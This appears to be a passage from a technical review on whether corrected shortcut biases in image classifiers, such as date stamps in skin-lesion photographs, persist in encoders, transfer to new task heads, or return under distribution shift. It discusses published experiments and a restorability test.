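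The starting models must also be about equally good at diagnosing lesions, since a head-corrected model that has lost a few points of accuracy could return to the shortcut sooner for that reason alone. Matching the models on initial loss or reporting results at several levels of initial accuracy would address this.

If the head-corrected model relapses no faster than the never-biased one, the correction has left no extra risk, even if both relapse faster than their erased versions. In that case the risk comes from the pretrained encoder and applies to every classifier built on it. If the head-corrected model relapses clearly faster, its earlier bias matters. The researchers could then check whether the probe's accuracy or the distance from the biased weights, both measured before the re-exposure, better predicts the number of steps to relapse. A quick relapse in the model that was biased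 and then erased would count against using probes to certify corrections.

The experiments so far suggest that the head-corrected model will more likely than not relearn the shortcut faster than the never-biased model, though the difference may be too small to notice in practice with a pretrained encoder and an accurate model. The fully retrained model is the more important test because it resembles exact purification. If it takes as long as the never-biased model to relearn the shortcut while a probe still detects the stamp, a developer who knows the artifact could prevent a fast relapse without erasing the stamp from the model's representations.

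## Do new task heads pick up the artifact?

A hospital that continues training the corrected lesion classifier starts from all the corrected weights, but a team that wants to judge how urgently patients need an appointment may take only the encoder, freeze it and train a new head on its features. This method, *fixed-feature transfer*, is popular because it takes little computation and needs few photographs. Replacing the old head also removes any Deep Feature Reweighting correction.

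This follows without an experiment. The new head learns from pairs $(f(x_i), y_i)$, where $f$ is the encoder, $x_i$ a photograph and $y_i$ its urgency. These pairs don't depend on the old head or the corrected one, so with the same photographs, settings and random seed, the team would get exactly the same urgency model whether it started from the corrected or the uncorrected classifier.

The new head will learn to use the date stamp if stamps also predict urgency in the team's photographs. They may well do so, because the specialist clinic prints dates and probably sees more urgent patients. If stamps appear at random, training pushes the new head's sensitivity to the stamp, $w \cdot v$, towards zero.

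The least obvious case is a head trained only on photographs without stamps. The data then doesn't set $w \cdot v$ directly, so its value depends on what the head learns about other things. Biased training may have left the stamp's trace $v$ pointing partly in the same direction as the features of melanoma. If so, an urgency head that gives weight to those features would rate stamped photographs as more urgent, even though it never saw a stamp in training.

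### Where the new head branches off

If a correction changed some layers and froze the rest, whether a new head can pick up the artifact depends on where it attaches to the network. RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to a layer $l$ and penalises the output's sensitivity to the stamp direction $h$ at that layer. A new head attached at $l$ or below therefore receives uncorrected features. In a ResNet where the old head is the only layer above $l$, this is true of every new head.

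If there are trainable layers between $l$ and the head, a new head on top of them receives features that the correction may have changed. But the penalty doesn't require those features to be free of the stamp. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the activations at $l$. A small step along $h$ moves the features by $Jh$, and the penalty is zero when

$$w \cdot (Jh) = 0$$

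for the old head's weights $w$. Suppose the stamp raises two features by 1 each. An old head with weights $(1, -1)$ cancels the two changes and passes the test perfectly. A new head with weights $(1, 0)$ gets the whole change. The correction protects every possible head only if $Jh$ itself is zero, and the loss has no term for that.

P-ClArC corrects the model by shifting its activations at test time. The correction carries over to a new task head if the team keeps the shift and attaches the head above it, but is lost if the team copies only the weights.

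Attaching a new head to an earlier layer does not avoid the artifact either. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a few examples, the artifact is background noise. The paper attaches classifiers at several depths of two networks and compares their accuracy on familiar and changed backgrounds. The accuracy gap appears at the first layer and grows to about 10% at the final features. These networks were uncorrected, so the result shows only that a head can pick up the artifact at any depth.

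### Bias that survives a change of task

The standard experiments on this come from Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They begin with a linear classifier whose weights $w_{src}$ come from a large source dataset. It has a bias if, for some direction $v$ in the input, $|w_{src} \cdot v|$ is large. A developer then continues training on a small target dataset, with fewer examples than input dimensions. For each example, the gradient of the loss is

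$$(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i)\,x_i$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. This is always a multiple of $x_i$, so after any number of steps the weights are $w_{src} + \sum_i c_i x_i$ for some numbers $c_i$. If no target example varies along $v$, then $x_i \cdot v = 0$ for all of them and $w \cdot v$ is exactly what it was before. Training doesn't correct what the new data never vary.

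The argument leaves out weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, which would shrink $w \cdot v$ even without any relevant data, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, 10,000 steps shrink $w \cdot v$ by about 5%.

Salman and colleagues tested this idea in real networks by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which cover 118 classes, without changing the labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset and transferred it to other image-classification tasks, whose training images had no squares. They then measured the share of correctly classified test images that the model got wrong once they added the square. Since a square can also cause errors by hiding part of an object, they compared each model with one whose source data had no squares.

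With a frozen encoder and a new last layer, models built on the biased source were more sensitive to the square across the whole range of target tasks. The bias also transferred when all layers could change, but less strongly. In a repeat on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, the bias again transferred with frozen features, but every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed more robust under full fine-tuning.

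Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the source model more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the models built on top. So a source model's reliance on an artifact may be a poor guide to how much a new head will rely on it, even before the source model is corrected.

Salman and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding the square to target images at random, so that it predicted nothing. This worked under full fine-tuning but couldn't fully prevent the transfer with frozen features. The frozen-feature result is a little surprising, because Deep Feature Reweighting corrects many models in much the same way. One possible reason is that the square suppresses some of the features that describe the object, and a new head can't recover information that the encoder has dropped, even though it can ignore an extra signal.

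Yellow squares are unlike most real artifacts, so the researchers also used ordinary image content. In one experiment, they trained a source model to tell cats from dogs on COCO photographs of everyday scenes, chosen so that people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 cat images and 485 dog images with no people in them. The fine-tuned model was still highly sensitive to people, whether or not the encoder was frozen. The linear argument applies here because the new data contained no people.

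The next experiment is harder to explain that way. It used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, to train models to tell old faces from young ones. The biased source data had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. Each of the three target sets had 10,000 faces, half of them old. One contained only women, one had 20% men, and one had 50% men. On all three, the models from the biased source were more sensitive to gender than models from a balanced source. This was true even when men and women were equally common among old and young faces and every layer could change, the treatment that had removed the yellow square.

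In their last case, Salman and colleagues did not tamper with the source data. ImageNet models tend to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a yellow circle and "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and overlaid these patterns on the test images. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, whether the encoder was frozen or trainable. A model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was unaffected.

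### Overwriting the bias with better data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They used a ResNet-50 and always trained every layer. To get a strongly biased encoder, they trained one network to recognise gender in CelebA, and for comparison they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people without an attribute to whom the model assigns it.

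For seven of the 11 attributes, starting from the gender network produced no more bias than starting from the most biased of the other networks, but it produced more for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. Pretrained bias mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few images. The gender network and the comparison network ended up with about the same bias after roughly 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

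In one set-up, Wang and Russakovsky then varied the share of women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data, while keeping it at 20% in the test data. The figures below are for MoCo, an encoder pretrained without labels.

| Women among training faces with eyebags | AUC | False-positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

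Giving more weight to some existing images, instead of collecting new ones, also helped but less, with a difference of −0.17 at 40%. On COCO, they took a network pretrained on scenes and fine-tuned it to recognise chairs. Raising the share of women from 20% to 40% cut the difference from −0.024 to −0.002, and the AUC stayed at 0.84.

This design doesn't separate inherited bias from bias learned from the new data. At 20%, eyebags correlate with men in the fine-tuning data, so part of the improvement comes from removing that correlation, which had nothing to do with pretraining. More data don't always help. On a version of COCO that they skewed heavily towards gendered objects, the difference between the gender network and its comparison grew when they raised the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000. They suspect that training on such skewed data keeps reinforcing the shortcut.

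Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman's team reached a different conclusion because it froze layers. That fits the yellow square, where balancing the data failed when the encoder was frozen but worked when it wasn't. It doesn't fit the old and young faces, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. Too little data can't explain that case, because there were 10,000 faces and even the eyebags models converged after roughly 4,000. A more likely explanation is that the source and target tasks were the same. The encoder had learned features for age that were already mixed with gender, whereas the network trained to recognise gender had no eyebag features to mix with gender.

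The two sets of results also agree more than the papers' conclusions suggest. One team tests whether any extra sensitivity remains and usually finds some. The other tests whether a developer can make the bias small without losing much performance, and finds that this is usually possible if every layer can change and the new data contain the artifact in the right proportions. A team that trains only a head meets neither condition by default.

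### New shortcuts on frozen foundation models

Many teams now build on encoders from large general-purpose models, whose weights they never change. A head on such an encoder can develop a shortcut that the encoder's original developers never had. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, which they have since revised, propose a way to find these shortcuts, called BEE. It uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same feature space. They freeze CLIP, start each class's weights in the new head at the features of the class name, and train the head on ImageNet. During training the weights drift away from the name. BEE then takes a list of concepts that have nothing to do with any class and ranks them for class $k$ by

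$$w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

where $M(c)$ is CLIP's representation of the concept $c$. A high score means that the weights for class $k$ have moved towards the concept compared with some other class.

For the class "fire truck", firemen scored highly. To check that this affected predictions, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each of several prompts and inspected them by hand. None of the images contained the wrong class.

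| Animal in the picture | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong class, with its share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

Păduraru and colleagues think the shortcuts come more from ImageNet than from CLIP, though they say formally separating the two is an open problem. Their evidence is that the same pictures caused errors in networks trained on ImageNet independently of CLIP. With firemen in the picture, a standard ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl, a large vision transformer 55.9%, and a ResNet-50 with weights from a newer training recipe 80.1%.

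They describe these shortcuts as persisting under full fine-tuning. Most of their evidence is weaker than this claim, because it comes from other networks trained on the same data and not from the same CLIP encoder with its layers unfrozen. They did test a few encoders both frozen and fully fine-tuned, and neither version was consistently safer. With shrimp and pasta as the shortcut, the large RegNet-Y 32GF lost about 14 points on Bernese mountain dogs with a frozen encoder and 22 points after full fine-tuning. With firemen as the shortcut, it lost about 3 points on peafowl with a frozen encoder and almost nothing after full fine-tuning.

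Firefighters are a legitimate feature for CLIP to represent, not the residue of an old shortcut. The new head learned a shortcut because that feature happened to correlate with the label in its own training data. A new head on a lesion encoder that had never been biased could learn a shortcut from printed dates in the same way, if the encoder represented the dates at all.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain which features a new linear head will rely on. Training normally favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or implicitly. When the features vary a lot in some direction, a small weight there is enough to change the score. If the stamp's direction has a standard deviation of 5 and the lesion's has 1, the stamp needs a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, and so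 incurs a twenty-fifth of the squared-weight penalty. If biased training enlarges the stamp's trace, a new head will therefore tend to rely on it more, even if a probe would detect the stamp perfectly either way.

Their remedy is to whiten the features before fitting the head, which means rescaling them so that all directions vary equally and none are correlated. It needs no labels for the artifact and no knowledge that one exists. In a simplified model with a core feature and an artifact, both with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ around values of $+1$ and $-1$, they prove that the whitened head's dependence on each approaches

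$$\text{core: } \frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2} \qquad \text{artifact: } \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}$$

Here $\zeta = 1 + \sigma^2$, $\rho$ is the correlation between artifact and label, and the dependence on the artifact is measured per unit of its original, unenlarged value. The size of the artifact's trace no longer appears in the expression.

With their settings, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the formulas give 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the artifact. This is close to ideal, but the core feature in that example identifies the class almost perfectly. With $\sigma = 1$, where the core feature alone would be right about 84% of the time, the formulas give 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening removes the advantage the artifact got from its size, but a head with a hard task will still use the artifact because it is informative.

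A team that knows the artifact can also penalise the head directly. Păduraru and colleagues tested this on data with no counterexamples, such as a Waterbirds training set with no waterbirds on land. Their penalty keeps the class weights equally similar to each unwanted concept. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 43.2% to 57.9%, while group DRO, which needs examples from the rare groups, got 38.9%. For blond hair in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

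### New heads on corrected encoders

The transfer experiments test whether a new model inherits bias from a source model that still uses its shortcut, but the lesion classifier no longer relies on its shortcut. This difference doesn't matter if the correction changed only the head, because the encoder is the same. For corrections that retrain the encoder, such as group DRO, until recently researchers could only infer from biased source models what a new model would inherit from a corrected one.

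Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this directly in *BiasFlow*. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare, and applied several standard corrections. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a model and then trains again with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. They froze each corrected encoder and trained a new head for the same task on the original, biased data. Separately, they continued ordinary training of each corrected model on those data for 30 epochs. They also trained a new head for a different task, recognising smiles. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

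| Correction | Corrected model | New head, biased data | 30 more epochs, biased data | New head for smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 74.2% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 72.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 71.3% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 74.0% |

Every correction roughly doubled worst-group accuracy, but training a new head on biased data removed the whole gain. This was inevitable for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer. (Its result differs slightly from the uncorrected model's because Deng and colleagues trained the two encoders separately.) It was not inevitable for group DRO or Just Train Twice, which could change every layer. A linear probe could still predict gender from all four encoders with 91.9% to 93.4% accuracy.

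The smiling results are more direct evidence about new tasks, and the corrections didn't help there either, since no corrected encoder beat the uncorrected one. The gaps between groups are much smaller than for blond hair, presumably because gender is a weaker clue to smiling.

The experiment has no never-biased encoder for comparison. A network trained on faces in which hair colour and gender were unrelated might also encode gender strongly, and a new head trained on the biased data might fall to about 40% on it too. The table therefore shows that these corrections gave a later head no protection, but not that the earlier bias made the result worse. The experiment also covers only one dataset of faces and one small architecture.

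When Deng and colleagues fitted new heads on data with equal numbers from every group, the heads reached about 79% to 84% on these encoders, so the encoders did contain the useful features. The balanced and biased heads were also trained with different algorithms, but the size of the difference suggests that the outcome depends largely on the new head's training data.

They changed the encoder itself by penalising, during training, the distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. With group DRO, this raised the new biased head's worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1% and lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2%. With Deep Feature Reweighting, the probe's accuracy fell further, to 67.5%, but the new head's worst-group accuracy reached only 44.4%. An auditor who ranked the two encoders by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong one as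 the safer base for a new head. For smiling, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% with group DRO but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% with Just Train Twice.

Researchers disagree about who should deal with the problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) argues for fixing the encoder before anyone attaches a head. Its method trains an image encoder to give an object the same features on any background, using a frozen copy's features for the object alone as the target. The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also recommends mitigation in the source model, based on earlier research on language models. Wang and Russakovsky prefer to adjust the fine-tuning data, partly because the people building the final application are more likely to know which correlations would cause harm there.

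The team building the urgency model may not know about the date stamp, however, even though the developer who corrected the lesion classifier does. The team can print stamps on a balanced share of its own photographs, or penalise the head's sensitivity to them, but only if the developer has told it that the encoder still represents the stamp.

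## Can the shortcut return under distribution shift without retraining?

Suppose now that nobody changes the corrected lesion classifier. A hospital installs it with the encoder and head exactly as the developer left them, and only the photographs are new. Write $T(x)$ for photograph $x$ with a date stamp printed on it, and suppose that the model's output $f$ satisfies

$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every photograph } x$$

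If a model gives every photograph the same score with or without the stamp, the shortcut cannot come back without retraining. Removing the stamps from any set of new photographs would leave every score unchanged, and so every diagnosis and error rate too. Stamps could become ten times as common, or move from the melanomas to the moles, and the model would perform just as it would have without them. This holds even if a probe can detect the stamp perfectly in the encoder's features, because the argument depends only on the scores.

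The equation covers only the stamps that $T$ prints. If a new camera prints a different stamp, the model has to satisfy the equation for that stamp too. So if the shortcut returns while the weights stay fixed, the correction must have removed the model's reliance on it only partly, or only for inputs like those the developer tested.

To tell whether the shortcut has returned at the new hospital, the same photograph has to be scored with and without a stamp. A fall in accuracy is not enough evidence, because the lesions there may be harder to diagnose. A correlation between the scores and the stamps is not enough either. Parikh and colleagues distinguish invariance, where a model's output stays the same when only the attribute changes, from statistical independence, where the outputs have the same distribution in groups with and without the attribute. An invariant model's outputs can still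 be correlated with the attribute. For example, if 80% of the stamped photographs and 10% of the others show melanomas, a good model that ignores stamps will still give the stamped ones higher scores on average.

### When only the mix of photographs changes

The simplest shift changes only how often stamps accompany melanoma. Suppose a corrected model still relies on the stamp a little. It correctly classifies 95% of the photographs where the presence or absence of a stamp matches the diagnosis (stamped melanomas and unstamped moles) and 85% of the rest. At the first hospital, 90% of photographs match, so overall accuracy is 94%. Accuracy is 90% at a hospital where half match, and 86% where 10% match.

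The model relies on the shortcut equally at all three hospitals, and its accuracy within each group is also the same. The new mix only makes an existing weakness more visible. Measuring worst-group accuracy at the first hospital would have revealed it, provided the test set had enough photographs of the rare combinations.

Parikh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for features. If an encoder's features have the same distribution in both groups within each diagnosis, they still do when the disease becomes more common in one group, as long as the patients within each diagnosis and group look the same as before. Features that have the same distribution in both groups overall can lose that property under the same change. Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data in which both groups had equal rates of the outcome, then tested them on data where the rates increasingly differed.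 For models whose features were aligned overall, the gap between the groups in the rate of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. For models whose features were aligned within each class, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. Their gap in positive predictions rose to 0.32, but an accurate model should show this when one group really has more cases.

This is a reason to prefer the within-class probe when a test has to carry over from one hospital to another. But the proof assumes that photographs with the same diagnosis and stamp status look the same at every hospital, which is no longer true if one of them uses a new camera.

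### How leftover reliance grows

RR-ClArC penalises the rate at which the output changes along the estimated stamp direction $h$, and measures that rate at the activations of the training photographs. The effect of moving a photograph's activations $a$ a distance $c$ along $h$ is the sum of the rates along the whole way:

$$\tilde{f}(a + ch) - \tilde{f}(a) = \int_0^c \nabla \tilde{f}(a + th) \cdot h \, dt$$

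The penalty controls the integrand only near points that training photographs reach. Suppose a neuron above the corrected layer outputs $\max(0, s - 2)$, where $s$ is the stamp's strength along $h$, and all the training stamps have strengths near 1. The neuron's output and gradient are both zero on every training photograph, so the neuron adds nothing to the penalty. A developer who adds and removes ordinary stamps also sees no effect. If a new camera prints a larger date with strength 3, the neuron outputs 1, which raises the melanoma score when the head gives that neuron a positive weight.

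The shortcut can return under distribution shift without retraining only if the layers above the corrected one are nonlinear, as in a VGG-16. If there is only a linear head, as in a ResNet-18, the gradient is the same at every point, so a penalty of zero on one photograph means zero on all of them. The model is then insensitive along $h$ to stamps of any strength, even though it still encodes the artifact.

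But the stamp may not lie along $h$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $h$ and the stamp's real trace $v$, and let $r$ be the direction of the part of $v$ that $h$ misses. A head with $w \cdot h = 0$ still has reliance

$$w \cdot v = \|v\| \sin\theta \,(w \cdot r)$$

Dreyer and colleagues' own estimate of $h$ had a similarity above 0.9. At 0.9, $\sin\theta$ is 0.44, so a perfect correction along $h$ could leave up to 44% of the largest effect a head of that size could have. The classifier-based estimates never reached 0.6, where the correction could leave up to 80%. These are worst cases, but training would favor putting weight on $r$ if the stamp predicts melanoma in the training data.

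The leftover effect also grows with the artifact. Suppose an ordinary stamp adds 0.3 to the melanoma score that the model converts to a probability. For a mole with a score of −0.5, the stamp raises the probability from 38% to 45%, so the diagnosis stays the same with a threshold of 50%. A stamp with three times the trace adds 0.9 and raises the probability for the same mole to 60%, which changes the diagnosis.

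The same stamps can cause more errors if the lesions change. If the moles' scores are spread evenly between −3 and 0, a stamp that raises each score by 0.3 moves 10% of them over the threshold of 0. If the new hospital sees less typical moles, with scores spread evenly between −1 and 0, the same stamp moves 30% over.

### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji designed a test for how easily a shortcut comes back through the model's existing head, a property called *restorability*. They strengthen the artifact's trace inside the network and check whether the old errors return. The weights stay fixed, so the test works like a distribution shift that makes the artifact stronger. The test has three steps, called find, gate and restore.

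To find the direction, they take photographs with known labels and artifacts, and run them through the frozen encoder. Let $z$ be a photograph's features, $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$, and $q$ a vector of length one that points from one class average to the other. For each photograph of class $c$ they compute

$$\tilde{z} = (z - \mu_c) - \rho\,\big(q \cdot (z - \mu_c)\big)\,q$$

Subtracting $\mu_c$ removes the difference between the classes. The second term removes part of what remains along the line between them, so that the direction doesn't simply track how typical a photograph is of its class. It removes none of the remainder at $\rho = 0$ and all of it at $\rho = 1$. Lu and Ji use 0.5. Each class gets its own direction $u_c$, which is the average $\tilde{z}$ of the photographs with the artifact minus the average of those without it, scaled to length one.

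The gate discards directions that look like noise. On a separate set of photographs, Lu and Ji measure each one's position along $u_c$. They compute the averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ and the variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ for photographs with and without the artifact, and from these

$$T_c = \frac{|m_1 - m_0|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2)/2}}$$

They keep the direction only if $T_c$ exceeds 0.5 and both groups have at least 20 photographs. Otherwise, they leave the class unchanged.

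To restore the association, they exaggerate each test photograph's position along its class's direction and pass the result to the original head:

$$z' = z + \beta\,\big(u_c \cdot (z - \mu_c)\big)\,u_c$$

With the default $\beta = 2$, the photograph ends up three times as far from its class average along $u_c$ as it was before. For a linear head with weights $w$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot z' - w \cdot z = \beta\,\big(u_c \cdot (z - \mu_c)\big)\,(w \cdot u_c)$$

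A photograph's score moves only if the encoder spreads photographs along $u_c$ and the head has weight on $u_c$. If $w \cdot u_c = 0$, the shortcut does not return, however well a probe can detect the artifact. Singh's entanglement measure does not include the head's weights.

Lu and Ji applied the test to ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, with five random seeds for each method. They used three two-class datasets: Waterbirds, the blond-hair task on CelebA (with 138 blond men among about 16,000 training faces) and SpuCoDogs. The SpuCoDogs task is to tell small dogs from big ones. In that dataset, 95% of the small dogs are indoors and 95% of the big ones are outdoors.

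They tested an ordinary network, a balanced retrain, Deep Feature Reweighting, group DRO, Just Train Twice, and four methods from machine unlearning, marked "A-". They changed the goal of these four from forgetting a class to making the artifact harder to predict from the features within each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy before restoration and how many points it fell afterward.

| Method | Waterbirds | Fall | CelebA | Fall | SpuCoDogs | Fall |
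|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% | 7.3 | 36.7% | 22.8 | 33.4% | 31.4 |
| Balanced retrain | 50.3% | 3.0 | 80.6% | 2.7 | 77.4% | 2.2 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 81.3% | 9.2 | 81.7% | 24.5 | 86.0% | 11.4 |
| Group DRO | 64.0% | 8.7 | 82.6% | 23.7 | 85.6% | 10.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 30.3% | 7.1 | 78.5% | 26.8 | 83.0% | 11.4 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% | 28.2 | 81.8% | 35.7 | 70.6% | 36.2 |
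| A-SCRUB | 28.3% | 19.9 | 57.2% | 32.8 | 55.8% | 45.8 |
| A-SalUn | 20.6% | 12.8 | 82.8% | 28.9 | 68.0% | 44.4 |
| A-SSD | 36.8% | 20.1 | 81.1% | 47.8 | 64.6% | 21.0 |

On CelebA, six of the seven corrections, leaving aside the balanced retrain, reach similar worst-group accuracy, between 78% and 83%. Restoration then lowers it by 24 to 48 points. Someone choosing between these models by their current accuracy could not tell which would lose the most accuracy under a stronger artifact.

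Probe accuracy also cannot explain which corrections are vulnerable, because it hardly varies between corrections while the falls range from 7 to 48 points. The within-class probe for the Waterbirds background reached 85.0% in the ordinary network and averaged 84.6% across the seven corrections, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between corrections. The corresponding accuracies were 77.6% and 77.4% on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs. The four methods built to make the artifact less predictable within each class evidently left it about as predictable as before.

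The averages and Lu and Ji's plot of probe accuracy against restorability both leave out the balanced retrain, even though it is the only method that resisted restoration on all three datasets. If the artifact is as easy to detect in the retrained model's features as in those of the other models, the retrained model is a clear case of harmless encoding. If the artifact is much harder to detect there, removing the encoding may have made the model stable.

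### Whether the returning errors come from the shortcut

Worst-group accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the artifact, since any damage to the features may hurt the weakest group first. Lu and Ji therefore repeated the restoration along random directions and along directions computed from shuffled artifact labels. These controls changed worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points or less on average and by 3.2 at most, while the real directions lowered it by an average of 16.5, 32.2 and 28.3 points on the three datasets.

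This is a weak control, because a random direction among 2,048 dimensions usually captures very little of the variation in the features. Exaggerating a photograph's position along such a direction barely changes its features, so accuracy should barely change either. In their tests of the method's design, they made a harder comparison by replacing $u_c$ with the direction that separates the two classes. Worst-group accuracy then fell by 18.0, 24.0 and 28.0 points, about as much as in the real test.

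The two differed in the kind of error they caused. Lu and Ji also count how often the model labels photographs in the rare combinations as the artifact suggests, for example calling a landbird over water a waterbird. Restoration along $u_c$ raised this shortcut error rate by 35.5 points on Waterbirds, 17.6 on CelebA and 25.2 on SpuCoDogs. Restoration along the class direction changed it by −1.0 to 2.5 points. The rise in shortcut errors is therefore better evidence of a returning shortcut than the fall in worst-group accuracy.

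The ordinary Waterbirds network lost only 7.3 points, about as little as Just Train Twice, because it had only 11.8 to lose. Its shortcut error rate rose by 35.9 points, so the small loss is not evidence that it resisted the shortcut.

The two measures conflict for Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds, the correction that matters most here. With two classes, every error on a rare combination is a shortcut error, so the shortcut error rate cannot exceed 100% minus worst-group accuracy. The reported changes imply a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% and a shortcut error rate of 55.4% after restoration, which cannot both be right if they come from the same test photographs. If the shortcut error rate is correct, worst-group accuracy fell by at least about 37 points instead of 9, and Deep Feature Reweighting is among the most vulnerable methods. Three other entries for the two-class datasets conflict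 in the same way, by 3 to 15 points. One is the balanced retrain on CelebA, whose shortcut error rate rose by 9.8 points while its worst-group accuracy hardly changed.

Lu and Ji suggest reading a probe accuracy above 70% as clear encoding and a fall of more than 15 points as substantial restoration. They present these cut-offs as guides to a plot, not firm rules, and the classifications depend on them. With a 15-point limit, Deep Feature Reweighting and group DRO pass on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs but fail on CelebA. With a 10-point limit they would also fail on SpuCoDogs, and with a 25-point limit they would pass everywhere.

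### How far the test resembles a real shift

The test uses each photograph's true label to choose the direction, which a real change in the photographs could not do. When Lu and Ji used the model's prediction instead, the average falls were smaller but still large, at 13.2, 25.5 and 18.5 points. They also tried a single artifact direction for both classes, which is closer to the effect of a new camera that prints the same stamp on moles and melanomas. This lowered worst-group accuracy by 11.5, 20.5 and 15.0 points and raised shortcut errors by 20.0, 8.5 and 11.5 points.

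The size of the exaggeration matters just as much. Only 5% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over land, so if the photographs used to find the directions have the same proportions, the class average is very close to the waterbirds over water. A waterbird over land is then 0.95 times the distance between the two groups away from that average, and $\beta = 2$ moves it outward by a further 1.9 times the distance between the groups. Real landscapes may never produce such features. The average fall on CelebA was 4.2 points at $\beta = 0.25$ and 32.2 at $\beta = 2$, so the damage grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. These models would lose a few points if the artifact were somewhat stronger, and only a far stronger one would bring the shortcut back in full.

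The direction is also uncertain, because there are so few waterbirds over land that one of the two Waterbirds directions is estimated from at most a few dozen images. On CelebA, the result depends heavily on $\rho$. The average fall was 38.7 points with $\rho = 0$ and 1.9 points with $\rho = 1$, which removes everything along the line between the class averages. Nearly all the restored error on CelebA therefore depends on the part of the gender direction that overlaps with hair colour.

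One explanation is that the encoder represents gender and blondness along partly the same direction, so a head that uses blondness must also respond to gender. Another is that blond men in the photographs have darker hair than blond women. The estimated gender direction would then contain information about hair, and exaggerating it would make the head less likely to classify these men as blond without reviving the shortcut. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and the choice of 0.5 is a compromise between them. An auditor could avoid this problem with a date stamp, because the same lesion can appear with and without the stamp, and the difference between the two sets of features contains nothing about the lesion.

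Lu and Ji did test date stamps, using a version of ISIC 2019 with several lesion types. They printed stamps more often on the melanomas in the training set, then ran each test photograph both clean and stamped. The balanced retrain was again largely stable. Deep Feature Reweighting lost 31.8 points of worst-group accuracy under restoration, the largest fall of any method, and A-SSD lost 17.9. With group DRO and A-NegGrad+, the main effect was that the models classified more stamped lesions of other types as melanoma. These results are the closest to the lesion classifier's case, and they are evidence against leaving its encoder unchanged. But here too, Lu and Ji strengthened the stamp in the features rather than printing darker or larger stamps on the test photographs, which would have shown the effect of a new camera.

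The comparison is also limited because their uncorrected network had far lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than the one Kirichenko and colleagues corrected (11.8% against 74.9%). Networks that depend so heavily on the background may have encoded it more strongly, in which case the restored errors would be larger than in a typical network.

### A head that resists restoration

Since the change in score depends on $w \cdot u_c$, retraining the head should be enough to block restoration. Lu and Ji tried this with the A-NegGrad+ networks by freezing the encoder and training a new linear head on both ordinary and restored features. The table shows the shortcut error rate before and after restoration, along with worst-group accuracy on ordinary features.

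| Dataset | Old head: worst-group accuracy | New head: worst-group accuracy | Old head: shortcut errors, before and after | New head: shortcut errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 38.9% | 52.8% | 49.6%, 86.5% | 28.5%, 23.3% |
| CelebA | 81.8% | 50.6% | 17.4%, 36.4% | 12.3%, 6.1% |
| SpuCoDogs | 70.6% | 79.2% | 26.8%, 61.2% | 20.6%, 24.8% |

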